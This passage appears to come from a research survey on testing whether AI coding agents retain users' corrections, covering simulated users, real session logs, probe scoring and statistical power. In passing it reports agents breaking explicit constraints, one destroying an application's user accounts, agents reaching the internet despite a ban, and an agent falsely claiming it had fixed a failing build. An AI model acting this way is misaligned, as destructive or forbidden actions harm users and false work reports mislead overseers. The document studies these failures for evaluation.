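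### Clear, patient and repeated corrections

Simulated users tend to state corrections in full. A simulator working from a written profile can state the rule, its scope and its exceptions, whereas a person may type "wrong file". The experiments on compaction and on written guidance suggest that explicit wording helps an instruction survive and makes it more useful later, so simulated corrections probably make retention look easier than it is. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring a related problem, in which an over-helpful simulator volunteers diagnoses that the agent should work out for itself. The researchers compare simulated and real sessions by how much of a task's information comes from the user and how much from the agent. A tester could apply the same check to corrections alone.

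If a simulated user objects every time the agent breaks a rule, as in MultiSessionCollab, a later success may show only that the agent can learn from repeated corrections, not whether one is enough. A tester can limit the simulator to one correction per rule, or report results by the number of corrections the agent received for each rule.

Some simulator faults lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to memory. A passive simulator may let an error pass, so the agent reaches the probe without having received the correction being tested. A simulator may also give a vague correction or correct the wrong issue. The tester therefore has to check the transcript for what the simulated user said before counting a later error as forgetting.

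The simulator should also stay silent during the probe. Zhou and colleagues ran TellOnce on SWE-Together as well, let it learn from 60 tasks, and tested it on the other 49. The simulated user kept giving feedback during the test tasks, unlike in their main experiments, so they scored both the agent's first answer and its final one.

| Model | First answer, no memory | First answer, TellOnce | Final answer, no memory | Final answer, TellOnce |
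|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.4 | 38.2 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 68.2 |

First answers scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher with TellOnce. Only these scores isolate what the agent carried over from earlier tasks. Sol's 5.4-point gain on the final answer also depends on how it used feedback during the test task.

### Unequal exposure to corrections

A good simulator responds to what the agent does, which also makes agents harder to compare. An agent that makes few errors receives few corrections and so has little to retain. In SWE-Together, MiniMax-2.7's User Correction score was 57% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. In SWE-WhatIf's adaptation test, the agent that avoided the errors received fewer messages than its counterpart in 43% of tasks.

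An invented example shows how badly this can distort a retention score. Three agents each do 100 runs of a learning task followed by a probe task. Without correction, agent A makes the error 10% of the time on either task, and agents B and C make it 60% of the time. The simulated user corrects the error whenever it occurs in the learning task. After a correction, A and B never repeat the error, while C makes it 30% of the time. Errors in the two tasks are otherwise independent.

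| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a correction | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors at the probe, never corrected | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors at the probe, after learning | 9 | 24 | 42 |
| Apparent gain over all runs | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| Expected errors removed where a correction was given | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Ranking the agents by apparent gain puts C, which forgets half the time, far above A, which has perfect retention. Ranking them by errors at the probe is also misleading, because B makes more errors than A but retains its corrections equally well. The last row shows the correct retention, which the tester calculates by dividing the gain by the share of runs that received a correction, then by the baseline. For C, that is 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30 points, or half of the baseline of 60.

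This calculation works only because errors in the example are independent. In real tests, the runs in which an agent errs may be harder than the others, which would make the agent more likely to err again at the probe whether or not it had retained the correction.

The same problem can affect comparisons between memory systems. In the TellOnce experiments, the simulated user followed the same policy with every system but corrected only the errors it saw, so a system that learned quickly would have received fewer corrections later on than one that kept failing. The number of corrections can also depend on the model. Without memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke preferences on the travel questions less often than GPT-5.6 Luna did, so the simulated user probably had less to correct in Haiku's work.

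*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) notes that a simulator can match how often people push back on average without changing that rate when the assistant behaves differently. Such a simulator would expose careful and careless agents to corrections about equally often, but many of its corrections to the careful agent would be unfounded.

Testers can equalise exposure more directly by writing the same error and correction into every agent's history, as Gumaan did with failed tool calls. Kim and colleagues' adaptation test suggests that a tester could instead instruct every agent to make the error, let the simulated user correct it, and remove the instruction from the history before the probe. Each agent would then make the error itself, but the model might treat the edited history as unusual because it would show no reason for the mistake.

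When a test lets corrections arise naturally, the results should include how many corrections each agent received, how many runs had none, and how often the simulated user repeated itself.

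## What records of real coding sessions show

Recorded sessions contain corrections that real users gave while working on their own projects, so a tester can study them without simulating a user. But the later tasks may not give the agent a chance to repeat its error, and there is no matching session without the correction to compare against. The tester therefore has to estimate retention from what users complained about and when.

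### Following a complaint through the log

In the web shop example, the tester would start the estimate from the developer's message about the config file, label what the message asks for, and check that the agent restored the file. The tester would then search the rest of the session, and the developer's next session on the same project, for another complaint about the same thing. Doing this for many corrections gives a rate of repeated complaints.

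A user may repeat a complaint because the agent never fixed the problem, not because it forgot the correction, so it is important to check whether the repair worked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined conversations in which users challenged an agent's account of its own work. After the first challenge, users were still dissatisfied in 203 of 661 messages (30.7%), compared with 17.9% of messages in a comparison sample. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a failing Windows build when it had not, and after further attempts the user wrote that it was "still failing in CI" (the project's automated checks).

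### Three kinds of pushback

SWE-chat, the collection by Baumann and colleagues, comes from developers who use a tool called Entire to record their sessions alongside the resulting code changes. The first release, in April 2026, had 5,851 sessions from 205 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). By September, it had grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from 707 repositories. Of the 589 users, 78% contributed more than one session, so a tester can often follow the same person across sessions.

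A language model labels each user message as ordinary or as one of three kinds of pushback:

| Kind | What the user does | Example from the shop | What to look for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing information or a new direction | "Put settings in the environment." | Another breach of the stated rule |
| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead | "Undo that." | The same unwanted change, if the tester can work out what the user disliked |
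| Failure report | Says that the result does not work | "The payment page still crashes." | The same failure after a confirmed repair |

These three kinds together make up the pushback rate of roughly 46% mentioned earlier, and users interrupt the agent in another 4.5% of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026. They overstate how often agents make mistakes, because the correction category includes changes of mind, such as when a user decides to skip the tests after all. The April data documented by Baumann and colleagues has a separate label for changed requirements, so a tester could exclude those messages.

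The labels are unreliable. The model that labelled the collection agreed with the researchers on 67 of 100 messages when choosing among the four categories, and on 79 when deciding only whether a message was pushback. A tester looking for repeated complaints needs correct labels on both the original message and the repetition. If labelling errors were independent, both labels would be right about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67).

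### Episodes of misalignment

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest analysis of such records. It combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. The resulting 20,574 sessions come from 1,639 repositories and were recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. About 60% took place in code editors with a built-in agent and the rest on the command line.

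Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment only if the user visibly objected. They had GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only in light of earlier messages, and support every episode with quotations. A second pass discarded 46% of the 29,896 candidate episodes, leaving 16,118. In more than a third of the discarded cases, GPT-5.4 had marked the agent as failing to do something that it might have done outside the log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine.

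Violations of explicit constraints were the most common type, at 38% of episodes. They made up 49% of episodes on the command line and 32% in editors. In one of the worst cases, an agent's change to a cloud configuration destroyed the accounts of an application's users. The developer objected, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the accounts again.

The agent repeated the error straight away, so this is a failure of uptake, although it looks like forgetting. The category closest to a retention failure is "context loss", in which the agent does not carry an earlier decision forward. For example, an agent might return to a page design that the user had already replaced. Only 4.3% of episodes have this label, while 36.5% have "instruction-following failure", a residual category for instructions that the agent had clearly received.

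These shares don't show that forgetting is rare, because a transcript may not show whether the user's instruction was still in the agent's context when the agent broke it. Causes were also hard to judge. The two researchers who labelled a sample agreed on the cause 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels 72% of the time.

The number of episodes also depends heavily on the definition. Baumann and colleagues found pushback after 39% of turns in SWE-chat's April release. Tang and colleagues took most of their command-line sessions from that release and found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in their command-line data. Their episodes can include several complaints, and their evidence rules were stricter, so rates of repeated complaints based on the two definitions can't be compared.

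### Who resolved the problem

The conversation showed a resolution in 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back. The agent corrected itself in 3.0%, and the user took over in 5.5%.

The 91.49% figure is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because the study looked only for problems that users had objected to. If an agent fixed its own mistake before the user commented, the study usually had no episode to count. The outcome of the other 90.7% of episodes is unknown, since users are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success. A visible resolution is evidence of uptake at most, and doesn't show that the agent retained the correction.

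### A growing share of constraint violations

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but a growing share of them were constraint violations. That share rose both in editors and on the command line, so the shift towards command-line sessions can't fully explain the increase. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than it rewards following a particular developer's rules.

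Constraint violations can make up a growing share of episodes even as agents break rules less often. For example, if episodes fall from 12 to 6 per 100 messages while the share of constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%, violations fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 messages. The trend suggests that agents have improved less at following constraints than at writing correct code, but it doesn't distinguish new violations from repeated ones.

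### Does trouble carry over to the next session?

Tang and colleagues also compared adjacent sessions in the same repository. The next session had at least one episode 51.9% of the time after a session with one, and 33.6% of the time after a session without. This 18.3 percentage point difference could mean that agents fail to learn from corrections, but it could also arise if some projects produce more episodes than others.

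In an invented example, two projects each have 100 pairs of adjacent sessions. Complaints appear in 60% of sessions on the difficult project and 20% on the easy one. The outcome of one session has no effect on the next.

| | Difficult project | Easy project | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint in the next session, after a session with one | 36 of 60 | 4 of 20 | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Complaint in the next session, after a session without one | 24 of 40 | 16 of 80 | 40 of 120 (33%) |

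Within each project, complaints are equally likely after either kind of session, but pooling the projects produces a 17-point gap, almost as large as the real one. Sessions do differ in how likely users are to complain. In SWE-chat, users push back on 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and applications, so a developer who spends two sessions on page layout will probably complain in both. Comparing sessions on similar work within the same repository would remove much of this effect.

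The study's more specific measure is the lift for each type of problem, calculated from pairs of adjacent sessions that both contain an episode:

lift = probability of the problem in the next session, given that the current one has it ÷ its overall probability in the next session

A lift of 1 means having the problem now doesn't change how likely it is next time. All seven types of problem had a lift above 1. The highest was 4.10, for malformed commands and similar errors in operating the computer, followed by 1.61 for faulty code. For example, an agent may keep writing commands for the wrong kind of terminal because the developer is still using the same machine.

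Constraint violations had a lift of at most 1.61, but common problems can't have a high lift. A problem that occurs in half of all sessions can't have a lift above 2, whereas one that occurs in 5% of sessions could reach 20. Lift also doesn't track individual corrections. Suppose the user corrects the agent for editing the config file on Monday, and the agent ignores a request for shorter replies on Tuesday. Both sessions contain a constraint violation, although the agent may have retained Monday's correction.

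### No recurrence in 74 exposures

Aggarwal and Ghalaty, who turned review comments into written rules, did track individual errors. None recurred in the 74 exposures described earlier, where an exposure is one rule in one later session. The agents worked on a single company platform of more than 35 services for about four weeks, and the set of behavioural rules grew from 5 to 18. Seven of those rules came from human reviewers, and the others came from automated reviews, failures in live systems and problems found without a reviewer.

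A run of zeros leaves room for a recurrence rate above zero. If the exposures were independent and each had a probability p of a recurrence, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁷⁴. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 5% is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/74) = 4.0%

The data are therefore compatible with a recurrence in one out of 25 exposures. But the exposures were not independent, because a session that came after eight rules counts as eight exposures. Only ten sessions came after the first rules. Counting sessions instead of exposures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26% for sessions with any recurrence. If the agent had a real chance to make these errors only in the four sessions devoted mainly to writing code, the limit is 53%.

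The larger problem is that there is no baseline for how often these errors occur without the rules. If the rate were 1% per exposure, 74 exposures would produce a clean record 48% of the time (0.99⁷⁴) even if the rules were useless. If it were 20%, a clean record would be almost impossible by chance and could be credited to the rules. Aggarwal and Ghalaty propose settling this by having agents with and without the rules work through the same queue of tasks.

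Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of having the rules in the agent's context, because the agents also went through a 15-item checklist before submitting code. The checklist may have caught errors that the agents would otherwise have repeated.

### What the logs leave out

A repeated complaint appears in a log only if the later task gave the agent a chance to repeat the error, the agent repeated it, and the user noticed and wrote about it. Suppose the shop's developer has 100 sessions from before the ban on editing the config file and 100 from after it, and 20 sessions in each group call for a new setting.

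| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Sessions that call for a setting | 20 | 20 |
| Sessions in which the agent edits the config file | 8 | 5 |
| Sessions in which the developer complains about it | 2 | 3 |

Among sessions where the error could occur, the error rate fell from 40% to 25%. Complaints per session rose from 2% to 3% because the developer was watching the file more closely after the first incident. A tester who relied on the complaint rate might wrongly conclude that the correction had backfired.

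Users also deal with many errors without comment. Tang and colleagues expect their data to capture constraint violations better than small coding mistakes, which a developer can fix in the editor without telling the agent. In SWE-chat's April release, only 44% of agents' code ended up in users' commits, the saved versions of a project, though the figure was 59% by September. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a user had deleted an agent's code, and in 92 the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. Some of these deletions were probably corrections that the user never mentioned to the agent, so a search for complaints would miss them.

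SWE-chat leaves out sessions that produce no commit, which may include those where the user abandoned everything the agent did. Developers may be particularly likely to give up after correcting the same error three times, so the worst retention failures could be the least often recorded. Both collections also include only people who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of SWE-chat comes from Entire's own repository.

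The agent may also change between sessions. If its provider releases a better model in between, the config-file error could disappear even if the agent doesn't remember the correction. The SpecStory exports don't record which model was in use, and 44% of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied don't identify the agent program either. SWE-chat does record the model, so a tester could compare only pairs of sessions that used the same one.

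SWE-chat also records tool calls, file paths and code changes, so a tester can look for repeated errors without relying on the developer to complain again. For the config-file rule, the tester could find every later session in which the agent added a setting and check whether it edited `config.yaml`. For rules that leave traces in files, this would catch errors the developer missed and exclude tasks where the error could not recur. The tester would still have to check whether the developer's later prompts or the project's instruction files repeat the rule, because a developer who has already corrected the agent once may restate the rule at the start of the next session.

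The baseline, how the agent would have behaved without the correction, is still the hardest thing to recover from session records. Earlier sessions by the same developer are a poor substitute because they include the failure that prompted the correction. Sessions by other developers who never gave the correction avoid that bias, but those developers have different projects and habits. If the tester can restore the project's files, they can establish the baseline by running the later task with and without the correction.

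## How probes are scored and how certain the results are

After running the later task with and without the correction, the tester has two sets of transcripts and files. The tester must then decide which runs repeated the error and whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Either decision can change the conclusion. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, the measured share of constraints lost in compaction rose from 19% to 24.5% when a different language model did the judging.

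### Five ways to score a probe

| Method | Strength | Characteristic error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| String check | Costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict | Matches words regardless of what they mean | Gamage searched reports for "STATUS:" and for bullet points |
| Executable test | Runs the code, so a plausible but broken program fails | Misses faults that its authors did not anticipate | Guo and colleagues ran security tests on each program |
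| Multiple choice | Makes every answer easy to score | Shows the model an option it might not have thought of | Wang and colleagues offered a choice between drafting and sending an email |
| Inspection of the final files | Examines what the user actually receives | Misses changes that the agent made and then undid | Zhou and colleagues looked for leftover debug files |
| Language model as judge | Can assess meaning in free text | May be consistently too lenient or too strict | Salle and colleagues had a model decide whether summaries kept a rule |

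In the web shop, a tester could search the agent's commands for `config.yaml`, but the search would also find commands that only read the file. Salle and colleagues used string searches as a first pass to look for cheating on ProgramBench. Their patterns flagged any command that might reach the internet, such as `curl` or `git`, and they expected most matches to be false alarms. Claude Sonnet 5 then made the final decision. Its input included little of the run beyond the matches and a list of the submitted files, so it was unlikely to catch cheating that the patterns had missed.

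A program that rejects all input passes every executable security test because no attack gets through, so Guo and colleagues also ran functional tests. To avoid counting technical faults as agent errors, they reran a task when the container did not start or the scoring program timed out.

The final files may not be enough to judge whether an agent followed a correction about preserving something. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user wants the agent to keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed. If the finished file has no such comment, the checker needs the earlier version to tell whether the agent deleted one. For the ban on editing `config.yaml`, the tester should save a copy before the probe and log every edit, because the agent might change the file and then restore it.

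### Choosing an answer and writing one

Wang and colleagues tested six of their rules both ways on the same tool-use histories. In the free-generation check, the model wrote its own reply or tool call, and GPT-5.4 classified it as compliant, non-compliant or unclear. The table shows compliance in per cent. The last column gives the range from counting every unclear reply as a violation to counting every one as compliant.

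| What the model could read | Multiple choice | Free generation, unclear replies left out | Free generation, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3 | 27.8 | 20.7–46.3 |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0 | 73.4 | 62.7–77.3 |
| Summary | 49.3 | 31.8 | 27.3–41.3 |
| Summary with the rule added after it | 97.0 | 99.7 | 98.7–99.7 |

Effective retention is low with both methods, at 11.2% for multiple choice and 5.5% for free generation. But before compaction, with the full history, the rule raised compliance by 22.7 percentage points in the multiple-choice test and by 45.6 points when the model wrote its own replies. One likely reason for the difference is that the multiple-choice test shows drafting as an option to a model that would otherwise have sent the email, which raises compliance even without the rule.

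Multiple choice can also make a model look more selective than it is, as it did in the PairPref study.

### Cases without a verdict

Unclear replies in the free-generation check made up about 26% of replies without the rule, 14% after compaction and 1% when the rule followed the summary. Leaving them out therefore removes a different share of runs from each condition, which is why the range is useful.

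Zhou and colleagues handle such cases differently in their main experiments:

violation rate = questions with at least one confirmed violation ÷ all questions

Questions where the judge could not decide, or where no preference applied, stay in the denominator and count as if the agent had complied. This can understate the violation rate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge confirms 30 violations and 40 cases of compliance, can't decide on 20, and finds that no preference applied in 10. The reported violation rate is 30%. Among the 90 questions where a preference applied, the true rate is between 33% (30 ÷ 90) and 56% (50 ÷ 90).

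The rule can also affect comparisons. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna without memory had a confirmed violation on 99.8% of questions, so at most 0.2% were undecided. With TellOnce, the rate was 34.7%, and some of the remaining 65.3% could be undecided. If so, part of the apparent improvement comes from missing verdicts. The measure also counts a question with one broken preference the same as one with four, so an agent could break far fewer preferences without lowering its violation rate.

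### How reliable the judges are

Raw agreement between two judges can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| What the judges assessed | Judges | Cases | Agreement | Kappa |
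|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary states an inserted rule | GPT-5.4 and a person | 50 | 100% | 1.00 |
| The same | Gemini 3.5 Flash and a person | 50 | 96% | 0.92 |
| The same | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,985 | 98.5% | 0.93 |
| Whether a ProgramBench summary keeps each of three rules | Claude Sonnet 5 and a person | 330 (110 summaries) | 94% | 0.80–0.96 |
| Whether a summary keeps a real user's constraint | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 269 | 88.8% | 0.68 |

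The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Salle and colleagues. In the last row, both judges rated most constraints as preserved, so they would have agreed about two thirds of the time by chance. The question was also harder than the one Wang and colleagues used, which asked only whether the summary stated the rule. In the last row, a clear implication also counted, and the judge had to consider whether an agent reading only the summary would still follow the constraint.

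GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter than Sonnet. It marked 22 constraints as dropped that Sonnet had marked as preserved, and the opposite happened only 8 times. Under both judges, summaries lost process instructions and scope exclusions far more often than feature requirements, but which of those two was lost most often depended on the judge. The broad pattern is therefore more reliable than the ranking or the exact percentages. On ProgramBench, Sonnet's labels differed from the person's in 21 cases. In 16 of them, Sonnet marked a rule as kept and the person did not, so the summaries probably lost slightly more rules than reported.

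Even the perfect agreement in the first row leaves some doubt, because the sample contained only 25 summaries that GPT-5.4 classified as keeping the rule and 25 that it classified as losing it. With all 25 verdicts in a group correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/25)). If GPT-5.4 were wrong about 11% of the rules it classified as lost, the six methods that kept 6% of rules on average would really have kept about 17%. The larger comparison with Gemini makes this unlikely, unless both models make the same mistakes.

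A judge's errors also affect the retention gain. If the judge is equally accurate with and without the correction, then:

measured gain = true gain × (share of violations detected + share of compliant runs recognised − 1)

Suppose a correction lowers the true error rate from 40% to 10%, and the judge detects 80% of violations and recognises 90% of compliant runs. The measured rates are then 38% and 17%, so a 30-point improvement is measured as 21 points. Judge errors that differ between runs with and without the correction are worse because they can show an improvement when there is none. A judge that can see the correction in one set of transcripts might look harder for violations there. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by hiding which system had produced each answer. A tester should also have people check a sample from each condition, since a single overall accuracy figure can hide differences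 in the judge's errors.

### Why five runs of one task are not five observations

An agent that edits the config file in one run of the newsletter task will often do so in the next, because the request and the surrounding code are the same. Five runs of one task therefore tell the tester less than one run of each of five tasks. The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (always the same result). With m runs per task, the number of runs a test needs grows by a factor called the design effect:

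design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.5 and each task has five runs, the design effect is 3, so the five runs give about as much information as 1.7 independent runs.

In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, but the 100 sessions continued from only 20 checkpoints, five from each. If all 100 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 22% to 40%. If the five sessions from each checkpoint always ended the same way, there would be only 20 independent observations, and the interval would be about 15% to 52%. The correct interval is between these two.

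A tester can allow for this by resampling whole groups of runs, as Guo and colleagues did with their 14 chains of security tasks. This means drawing 14 chains at random from the original 14, with repeats allowed, keeping all the runs from each chain drawn, and recalculating the gain. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With so few chains, even this interval may be too narrow.

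Salle and colleagues calculated intervals for their task scores by resampling individual runs. The PaperBench intervals therefore show how much the scores might change if the agents repeated the same three papers, but are little guide to scores on other papers. In their test of whether lost rules lead to cheating, the 4,980 cases came from only 60 runs. All 26 violations broke the ban on internet access, so the cases for the other two rules added nothing to the comparison. Agents broke the internet rule in 23 of 1,309 cases when the summary had omitted it and in 3 of 351 when the summary had kept it.

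### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a correction lowers the error rate from 27.5%, the baseline in the PRECEPT study, to 20%. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For independent runs, the number needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

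The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to that standard's 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.275 and p₂ = 0.20, n is about 500 runs per condition. If each task is run five times and the within-task correlation is 0.5, the tester needs three times as many runs, or about 1,500 on 300 tasks in each condition. Guo and colleagues had 27 different probe tasks.

These numbers apply when each condition uses different tasks. When both conditions use the same tasks, as in the PRECEPT study, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. In the best case, where the correction helps equally on every task, about 250 runs per condition would be enough. But corrections usually help more on some tasks than others, so a test still needs many tasks.

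Repeating the same tasks more times soon adds little precision to average scores. Guo and colleagues found that the standard errors of their average scores were at most 5% larger with ten runs per task than with twenty. The extra runs helped more when comparing two conditions on the same tasks, reducing the standard error from 1.00 to 0.82 points in one comparison.

The new-session results in the same study show how much the results of an underpowered test can vary. The retention gain was 5.2 points for Codex, 1.9 for Claude Code and −3.8 for Qwen Code. None of these agents had saved anything about the fix, and all three ran on the same language model, so the nine-point spread is probably mostly noise and gives no meaningful ranking of the agents' memory.

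### Few users and changing models

In the main TellOnce experiments, each agent answered 474 ClawArena questions for each of only three simulated users, so estimates for users in general are uncertain despite the large number of answers. When Luna received all the learned rules as text, its violation rate was 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points across the users. Treating the three users as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 100%. For the full TellOnce system, the interval is about 16% to 53%. Comparing the two conditions user by user could give a more precise estimate of the difference, but three simulated users would still be weak evidence about users in general.

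Zhou and colleagues took the 29 checks in their earlier test from one person so that differences between users would not obscure differences between ways of supplying the rules. This is suitable for comparing those methods, but the compliance rates may not apply to other people.

Models being compared often also differ in agent program or reasoning effort. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and the two GPT-5.6 models in Codex, with Luna at medium reasoning effort and Sol at low. A gap between Luna and Haiku could therefore come from the model or the agent program. Salle and colleagues used one program for every model but set Claude Opus 4.6 to maximum reasoning effort and the GPT models to medium.

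Results also go out of date quickly. Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and both companies have since released newer models. Even models in use at the same time differed widely in how many rules their summaries kept, so an average from early 2026 is a poor guide to how a current agent will perform. The reasons for using controls and new probes apply to any model. If researchers publish their histories, probes and scoring programs, others can repeat the test on new models.

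### What a retention result should report

- The baseline incidence rate, the recurrence rate and the retention gain, with the number of users, tasks and runs per task behind them
- How many runs received the correction, and how many passed the uptake check
- The wording of the correction, what came between it and the probe, and whether the agent received a reminder
- Recall and compliance for the same corrections, as separate figures
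- How often the agent applied the correction where it should not have, and how often it completed the task
- The scoring method and, for a language-model judge, its prompt and its agreement with people in each condition
- The number of undecided, inapplicable and failed runs, with the result under both extreme assumptions about the undecided ones
- A confidence interval for the gain, based on resampling whole tasks, chains or users
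- The exact model, agent program, reasoning effort and date
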